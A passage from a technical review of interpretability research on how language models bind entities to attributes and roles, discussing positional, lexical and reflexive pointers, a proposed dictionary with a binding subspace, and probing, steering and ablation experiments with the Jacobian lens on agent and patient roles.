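In the second prompt, the answer is "pie" and Ann is in the second group. After the copy, a positional pointer leads to the second group of the first prompt, so the model should answer "jam". A lexical pointer leads to Ann's group in the first prompt, so the model should answer "ale". A reflexive pointer leads to "pie". If the copied activation had no effect, the answer would remain "tea".

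They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and two of those models on all ten tasks. With 20 groups, the positional pointer determined the answer almost alone at the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. There, the models relied more on the other two pointers, mainly the reflexive pointer when the answer was the first item in its group and the lexical pointer when it was the last.

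The apparent reflexive pointer could instead be the answer itself, already retrieved and copied over. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by making the second prompt's answer "cod", a word absent from the first prompt. The model answered "cod" when they copied the activation from one layer later than usual, but not when they copied it from the usual layer. So the activation at the usual layer held a pointer whose target was missing from the first prompt.

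### A combined model of retrieval

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then fitted a formula for the score of each group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}.

i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers lead to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, with a width σ that depends on i_P. Each of the other two terms adds a fixed amount to a single group. With 20 groups, there are 44 parameters to learn. The data were 8,000 probability distributions, one for each combination of the three indices, each averaged over 150 interventions on Gemma-2-2b. The table gives the similarity between predicted and actual distributions, where 1 is a perfect match.

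| Version of the formula | Answer is first in its group | Answer is second | Answer is third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pointers | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical pointer | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional pointer | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional pointer only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional pointer only, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
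| All groups equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The main comparison, 0.95 for the full formula against 0.44 for an exact positional pointer, exaggerates the case against position, because the exact pointer puts all its probability on one group and scores badly whenever it is slightly off. A blurred positional pointer is a fairer baseline. It scores between 0.69 and 0.84 alone, and adding the other two pointers still clearly improves the score. However, the formula predicts averages under interventions that make the pointers disagree. In ordinary text all three lead to the same group, and when Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional pointer agree with one of the others, the model consistently chose the group on which they agreed.

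The mixture also changes with the length of the text. Adding neutral sentences between the groups weakened the lexical pointer and made the positional one stronger but less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group.

These results are consistent with the earlier ones. Feng and Steinhardt used lists of two or three pairs, which have almost no middle, and their clean swaps are expected where the positional pointer is strongest. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses the same division into three mechanisms in its study of how attention heads match queries with keys.

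*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) studies texts in which something has one value in reality and another in, for example, a character's beliefs. It reports that a later mention of that thing encodes both values separably, and links this to the lookback mechanism. A complete address might therefore need a coordinate for the "space" a fact belongs to, as well as those for entity and relation.

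### A dictionary with a binding component

None of these studies set out to build a dictionary, but together they suggest one. For the activation of token t, it would have the form

zₜ = a + Σᵢ fᵢ(t)dᵢ + Bcₜ.

Here a is a constant, the dᵢ are ordinary sparse latents for content, B spans a small binding subspace, and cₜ gives the token's coordinates in it. All tokens share the content latents and B. The match between tokens s and t is cₛᵀMcₜ, where the matrix M is also learned.

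Suppose the text describes a red square and a blue circle, cₜ has a single coordinate, and M = 1. The tokens "red" and "square" have c = 1, and "blue" and "circle" have c = −1. The match is 1 for red and square and −1 for red and circle. Swapping the coordinates of "red" and "blue" gives a red circle and a blue square without changing which content latents are active at any token. Swapping the coordinates of "square" and "circle" as well restores the original pairing, as in Feng and Steinhardt's experiment.

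Composite latents do not allow this kind of edit. Swapping the colours would instead mean switching off "red square" and "blue circle" and switching on "red circle" and "blue square", which is possible only if the dictionary has learned the latter two. Eight colours and eight shapes require 64 composite latents, or 16 × 7 = 112 role-specific latents if objects can appear in up to seven places. A dictionary with a binding component requires only 16 content latents and the few columns of B, regardless of the number of places.

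New pairings should also be easy to handle, because the content and the identifier are separate terms. The evidence is indirect but fairly good. Feng and Steinhardt estimated identifiers by averaging over many names and countries, and these estimates worked on individual passages with many different pairings. Identifiers from the food task even worked on countries. However, these tests used vectors that the researchers computed by hand, not a learned dictionary.

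A flat dictionary could do part of this. If identifiers took a few separate values, such as "first" and "second", the dictionary could have one latent for each value and combine them freely with content latents. The code for "red" would then be the pair "red" and "first", and one could find the bound shape by looking for another token with "first". But the sparsity penalty would favour a single latent for "red in first place", and a flat dictionary would tend to tile identifiers that vary continuously. A block with no penalty on its coordinates avoids both problems, so the binding component could be a block of the kind Fel and colleagues use, active on every token that names an entity or an attribute.

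### Obstacles to learning the component

The main difficulty is that the reconstruction error does not favour binding. If the coordinates cₜ carry no penalty, training will use B for whatever dense information reduces the error most, which might be token position, sentence structure or some general property of the text. With the content latents held fixed, the best B would consist of the directions of greatest variance in what those latents fail to reconstruct, and identifiers may account for only a small part of that variance.

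The usual training objective also doesn't include the match between tokens, because it treats each activation separately. A dictionary could reconstruct every token's activation perfectly without learning M. It is hard to avoid this problem by looking at a single token, because the model may never collect all the bindings in one place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) followed objects that move between boxes and found that Llama-3.1-70B does not encode the overall state in the final token's activation.

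All the subspaces described above depended on information that a dictionary would not normally have.

| Work | What the component encodes | What the method needed |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and Steinhardt | Which pair a token belongs to | The place of each pair in the passage |
| Dai and colleagues, 2024 | Order of mention | Templates in which order is a main source of variation |
| Feng and colleagues | Whether two tokens match | The right answers to questions about the text |
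| Dai and colleagues, 2026 | Entity index and relation index | Both indices for every attribute |

The 2024 method of Dai and colleagues is formally unsupervised, since principal component analysis uses no labels. But the templates served much the same purpose as labels by limiting sources of variation other than order of mention. Ordinary text varies in many other ways, and there is no reason to expect order of mention to account for the most variance.

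Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, trained a probe that learned to divide representations into slots without labels for what each slot should represent. Their prompts describe eight characters in turn, each with one of 15 traits, such as "brave" or "patient". At each token, the probe has to predict the traits of all the characters introduced so far. It has four sets of linear classifiers, shared across characters, and learns which set to use for each character at each token. On Qwen3-32B, one set specialised in the character currently being described and another in the one before. The probe still needed labels for the traits. Replacing those labels with the latents of a sparse autoencoder would be one way to build a dictionary that needs no labels.

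Bogdan and Lindsey's findings also complicate the formula above, which gives each token one set of binding coordinates. In Qwen3-32B, a single token carried the traits of two characters at once, with one slot for the current character and another for the previous one. The two slots used largely unrelated directions, and their patterns of similarity among traits correlated at only 0.34. Bogdan and Lindsey conclude that the previous character's slot is not simply a rotated copy of the current character's. Content latents shared by all slots would therefore describe the current character well and the previous one poorly, unless the dictionary learned a more flexible map between slots.

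The model could use the extra slot to answer who came after Alice in the list, but not who in the list was tall, even though a linear probe could read that answer from the slot. Most of the models that Bogdan and Lindsey tested struggled with sentences that force two bindings onto one token, such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food". Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could handle such sentences, so newer models may bind in ways that these experiments have not uncovered.

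The mixture of pointers is a further problem for a binding component. It would represent positional tags well and might also cover reflexive ones, but lexical binding requires the token "pie" to contain something that identifies Ann, which is content in a second role. In a flat dictionary, this would appear as an echo feature, such as "Ann as the person this item belongs to". Swapping only the positional tags in the middle of a long list would probably often fail to change the answer, because the lexical and reflexive pointers would still lead to the old one. The edit should work best on short lists and at the ends of long ones. Swapping tags would not affect direct binding, as in the multiple-choice task.

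A dictionary could be trained on many pairs of texts that differ only in one word, such as "red" in one and "green" in the other. The content code at that token should change between the two texts, while the binding coordinates should stay the same. This training would not require labels for which items belong together. Token position and grammar also stay the same when the word is replaced, so the training would narrow down the candidates for B but not isolate binding. Training M to predict which tokens the model's attention heads connect would add information about matches, and exchanging coordinates between tokens would then show which coordinates affect the model's answers.

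A fair test would also use different words for training and testing. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) does this for hand-computed identifiers. It estimates the vectors for the first and second pair from half of the entities, swaps them in prompts about the other half, and counts how often the model switches to the other entity's attribute. The same split applied to a learned dictionary would show whether the binding coordinates are free of content or work only for words the dictionary was trained on.

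## A word-indexed dictionary tested for role binding

Feng, Dai and others needed labels or carefully built templates to find binding subspaces in language models. Another approach is to check whether an existing dictionary already represents binding. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, did this for three large language models, using sentences such as "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor". They were interested in monitoring, where a tool that only lists concepts gives the same list for "the model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model".

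### One direction per word

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the dictionary, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They compute it from the model's own derivatives instead of training it to reconstruct activations. A small change to the activation at one layer changes the final-layer activation at the same token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these first-order changes, and averaging it over positions and a thousand prompts gives a matrix J. If u_w is the vector that the model uses to score word w at its output, the dictionary's direction for that word is

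v_w = Jᵀu_w.

For any direction r, the inner product v_w·r is therefore the average change in the score of w per unit step along r. (The "words" are tokens, so some are only pieces of words.)

To find which words an activation h contains, Dawlah and colleagues use a greedy procedure:

1. They pick the word whose direction has the largest inner product with the part of h not yet explained.
2. They refit the strengths of all the words picked so far, allowing no negative values.
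3. They subtract the result from h and repeat, up to 16 words.

The fitted sum is the dictionary part of the activation, and the rest is the remainder. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found about 25 words meaningfully active at a time, and the dictionary part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance. The dictionary part still strongly affects what the model reports. When they asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then swapped in the dictionary part of another item's representation, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. When they swapped in the remainder instead, it reached the top five in 5 per cent.

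The word-indexed dictionary is flat and has no composite latents, except where a single word happens to name a combination. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the model binds the dictionary's concepts together, for example by assigning them roles.

The dictionary may miss roles because of how it is built. Suppose r marks the doctor as the agent, the one who acts. A step along r should make the model more likely to answer "doctor" when asked who acted, and less likely when asked who was acted on. If the two effects are equally large and equally common, they average to zero, and the direction for "doctor" has no component along r. Ostrow, Qian and Liu (2026) show more generally in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens favours directions along which small changes grow strongly and coherently through the network. They confirmed this on a Bayes filter and a toy transformer,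 but did not study roles.

### Agents and patients

Each family of test sentences keeps the target noun, its partner and the verb fixed, and includes every combination of the target's role and position. The patient is the one acted on. In this example, the target is the doctor, and the last column is log(P(doctor)/P(lawyer)) when the model answers "Who treated someone?"

| Sentence | Doctor's role | Log-odds |
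|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | Agent | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Agent | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | Patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Patient | −2.38 |

The main experiment used three noun pairs (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) and four constructions: active and passive sentences, clefts such as "It was the doctor who…", relative clauses, and sentences about giving. Each combination of noun pair and construction had 50 families of sentences, for a total of 2,400 sentences. Dawlah and colleagues read the activations about three quarters of the way through each model and trained linear probes to classify the target as agent or patient. As a control, they projected the activations onto a random subspace of rank 16.

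These are the accuracies at the last token of the sentence, when training and test sentences use the same noun pair. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Decoded from | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Remainder | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| Dictionary part | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

The dictionary part clearly lacks most of the role information that a probe can find elsewhere. It is less certain that it has less of this information than a random subspace, because the difference on the two Gemma models is 1.6 percentage points and each score, with 2,400 sentences, has a sampling error of at least one point.

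The high scores in the first two rows are also weaker evidence for a role code than they appear. For each noun pair there are only 16 sentence types (four constructions, two roles and two positions). A linear probe can split 16 distinct points in a 5,120-dimensional space into any two groups. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising each type separately, without any direction for "agent", unless whole constructions are held out.

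In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied four older models with up to eight billion parameters. They trained classifiers to detect whether two sentences had the same agent and patient, using ten sentence structures for training and two held-out structures for testing. Accuracy from hidden activations was mostly below 0.6, while the best attention head in BERT reached 0.79. But whether two roles match depends on their product, which a linear classifier computes poorly, so the low scores do not rule out a role code in the activations.

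The timing of the question also matters. The model reads the question about roles only after the sentence, so the question can't have affected the activations in the table. Gurnee and colleagues found that a question can change what enters the dictionary part. When they asked the model when the events in a passage took place, "past" was among the top words as the model read the passage. The word was not among them when they asked the model only to continue the same passage, although the continuation was in the correct tense. Asking "Who treated someone?" before the sentence might likewise bring role information into the dictionary part.

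### Quadratic probes

A linear probe could also miss roles that the dictionary part represents indirectly. Let s be +1 if the target comes first and −1 if it comes second, and let a be +1 for an active sentence and −1 for a passive one. The target is then the agent exactly when s·a = +1, although neither s nor a alone predicts the role. This is a realistic possibility because the strongest dictionary words on Gemma-3-27B-IT included "Passive", "noun" and "sentence".

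Dawlah and colleagues therefore tried a quadratic probe with 2,048 random products of activation entries. At the target noun's token, it scored 0.522 on the dictionary part for Qwen and 0.449 for Gemma-3-12B, and the random subspace scored higher. These figures appear to come from a harder test, in which the probe is tested on a noun pair it was not trained on. Even the full activation scores only about 0.6 on that test. The probe also shouldn't be expected to find s·a at the target's token when the target comes first, because the model has not yet read whether the sentence is passive. A quadratic probe at the last token, trained and tested on the same noun pair, would be a more informative comparison.

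### Transfer between noun pairs

At the last token, a role probe trained on doctors, nurses, teachers and students did much worse than guessing on drivers and passengers. Its accuracy was 0.283 for the full activation, 0.281 for the remainder and 0.320 for the dictionary part. One might expect the probe to transfer if the network has a general code for "agent". Dawlah and colleagues attribute the failure to the probing set-up because it occurs with every source of activations. Alternatively, the network may code roles separately for each noun pair, which would favour composite latents.

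The mathematics supports Dawlah and colleagues. Suppose the network has slot matrices, A for agents and B for patients, and the pair consists of a target p and a partner q. The two kinds of sentence give Ap + Bq and Aq + Bp, which differ by

(A − B)(p − q).

A probe trained on doctors and nurses learns the direction (A − B)(doctor − nurse), but classifying drivers and passengers requires (A − B)(driver − passenger). These directions can be orthogonal even when the code is perfectly factored. A general role code would not help, because nothing in the new sentence indicates which noun the experimenters chose as the target. Transfer should therefore fail whether the code is factored or composite.

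That explains chance performance but not a score of 0.283. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) describes how below-chance scores can arise in brain imaging. In its example, measurements depend only on whether a trial comes first or second, and the experimenters balance this order across four runs. When they hold out one run, two of the remaining three have the opposite order, so the classifier learns the wrong rule and gets every test trial wrong.

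Something similar could happen with three noun pairs if the target has more of some attribute than its partner in two pairs and less of it in the third. When the third pair is held out, a probe that relies on this attribute gets it entirely wrong. When one of the other pairs is held out, the two training pairs cancel and the probe can only guess. The average is (0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.33, close to the observed scores. This is a conjecture that could be tested by checking the accuracy for each held-out pair. It would also explain why the dictionary part scored 0.320 on all three models. If every pair had its own unrelated code, the expected score would be 0.5, so a score well below that suggests the pairs share something.

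At the target noun's own token, the probe does not need to know which noun is the target, and transfer is a fairer test.

| Decoded from | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.594 | 0.644 | 0.601 |
| Remainder | 0.626 | 0.603 | 0.605 |
| Random subspace | 0.713 | 0.613 | 0.575 |
| Dictionary part | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.510 |

The highest possible score is probably about 0.75 rather than 1. These models read from left to right, so when they reach "doctor" in "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer", they have seen only "The doctor" in both cases. The activations are therefore the same although the roles are opposite, and a probe can only guess. If the other constructions work the same way, this affects half of the sentences. Assuming 50 per cent accuracy on those, the full activation gives an accuracy of 69 to 79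 per cent on the other half, and the dictionary part gives 52 to 55 per cent.

The random subspace on Qwen reaches 93 per cent by the same calculation. Any linear probe on this subspace is also a linear probe on the full activation, so the full activation must also contain a direction that transfers well. The full probe probably missed this direction because it had to fit 5,120 dimensions with only 1,600 training sentences from two noun pairs. Its weak transfer is therefore poor evidence for a role code specific to each pair.

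Good transfer would not prove that the model has a general role code either. In an active or passive sentence, the second noun is the agent if it follows "by", so a probe could just detect that word. *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* makes a related point about brain imaging, where a decoder can work in a new context even if the underlying representation depends on context.

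A better test of composite coding would recombine familiar nouns. In a factored code, the direction for doctor and nurse plus the direction for nurse and driver equals the direction for doctor and driver, since

(A − B)(doctor − nurse) + (A − B)(nurse − driver) = (A − B)(doctor − driver).

One could train on the first two pairs and predict the third. If each pair had an unrelated code, the prediction would fail.

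### Steering

Dawlah and colleagues tested whether the model uses a direction to assign roles by adding it to the activation and measuring the change in the answer. Their main method builds the direction by averaging the gradient of the target's score minus its partner's score over example sentences. This is close to how the J-lens would build v_doctor − v_nurse, so the direction may mostly promote the word "doctor". On Gemma-3-12B, pushing the activation one way along the direction raised the log-odds of the target by 0.94, and pushing it the other way lowered them by 0.99. A random push changed them by 0.01. One could also ask "Who was treated?" to distinguish a push towards a word from a push towards a role, since a push towards the agent role should make "doctor" a less likely answer to that question.

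The binding score measures how much the push narrowed the gap between sentences where the target is the agent and sentences where it is the patient. In the doctor and lawyer example, the average log-odds are 8.56 and −1.69, a gap of 10.25. Adding 0.94 to both leaves the gap unchanged and gives a binding score of zero. If pushes in each direction fully overrode the original roles, the score would be 10.25. The observed scores were −0.0006 on Qwen, −0.014 on Gemma-3-12B and −0.181 on Gemma-3-27B-IT. Pushing along the direction of a noun absent from the sentence gave −0.0046, −0.031 and −0.216, so the role direction had no specific effect on binding.

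This is weak evidence that the direction is irrelevant to binding. The strongest push on Gemma-3-27B-IT moved the log-odds by about 1.3, small next to a gap of around 10. An independent check of the editing method also failed on all three models. Swapping the dictionary components of two nouns, such as "doctor" and "nurse", should have made the other noun a more likely answer, but its probability changed by at most 0.0048, below the required minimum of 0.05. Dawlah and colleagues accept that the edits may have been too weak.

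The edits covered one layer and one token, whereas Gurnee and colleagues made their swaps at every token. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports a weak but positive effect of such swaps on Qwen 3.6 27B. In a separate experiment in that review, steering along the directions of words that mark ambiguous text had no effect at any single position. As a stronger check, Dawlah and colleagues suggest patching in the activation from the sentence with the opposite roles.

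### Ablation

They also removed the activation's projection onto its ten strongest dictionary directions. To account for general damage, they compared the role question with a recall question that asks which participant fits a professional cue. For each question, the margin is the average log-odds in favour of the right answer. The binding deficit is the share of the role margin lost minus the share of the recall margin lost. The table shows the results for ablation at the target noun's token.

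| Model | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Binding deficit | Deficit, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.883 | 0.736 | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.990 | 0.740 | 0.275 | 0.006 |

Dawlah and colleagues count only Gemma-3-27B-IT as a positive result. Its deficit was similar with two other versions of the lens (0.299 and 0.280). Gemma-3-12B has almost the same deficit, but they set it aside because the recall and role questions differed in difficulty for it, and recall also got worse. So it is unclear whether the effect is confined to one model. Ablation at the last token had almost no effect on any model.

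Removing the dictionary part harms binding even though a probe can hardly find roles in it, possibly because the model needs the noun's identity to answer the question. The model may keep the role elsewhere, use it to find the right token, and then read the word "doctor" from the dictionary part. The recall question was meant to control for lost identity, but the two questions may depend on identity differently. Comparing the damage by target position would help test this explanation. When the target comes first, its activation is the same in both roles and cannot contain the role, so if the damage were equal to that in later positions, the model would have lost something other than the role.

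### Dictionaries learned by reconstruction

These results are weak evidence about sparse autoencoders. The J-lens selects directions by their average effect on words, whereas an autoencoder mostly has to reconstruct the remainder, from which probes read the role almost perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of autoencoder latents point along J-lens directions, and that the others mostly represent low-level syntax and bookkeeping. Those others could include role-specific latents like those Zhang and McCoy constructed from tensor products. The *Review* also predicts that autoencoders capture more of the important concepts than the J-lens does, along with many more unimportant ones.

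As with identifiers, however, an autoencoder could lose the role information if that information accounts for little of the variance. To test this directly with the same sentences, one could try to decode the role from the autoencoder's reconstruction and from its error, using held-out constructions and new combinations of nouns. One could then check whether any single latent responds to "doctor as agent".

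The experiment also does not compare composite latents with an alternative, because the J-lens has no latents for combinations such as "doctor as agent". Gurnee and colleagues describe ways to derive similar directions for multi-token phrases. Directions for "the doctor treated" and "treated the doctor" would be close to composite latents, and adding them would show whether they recover the roles that single-word directions miss.
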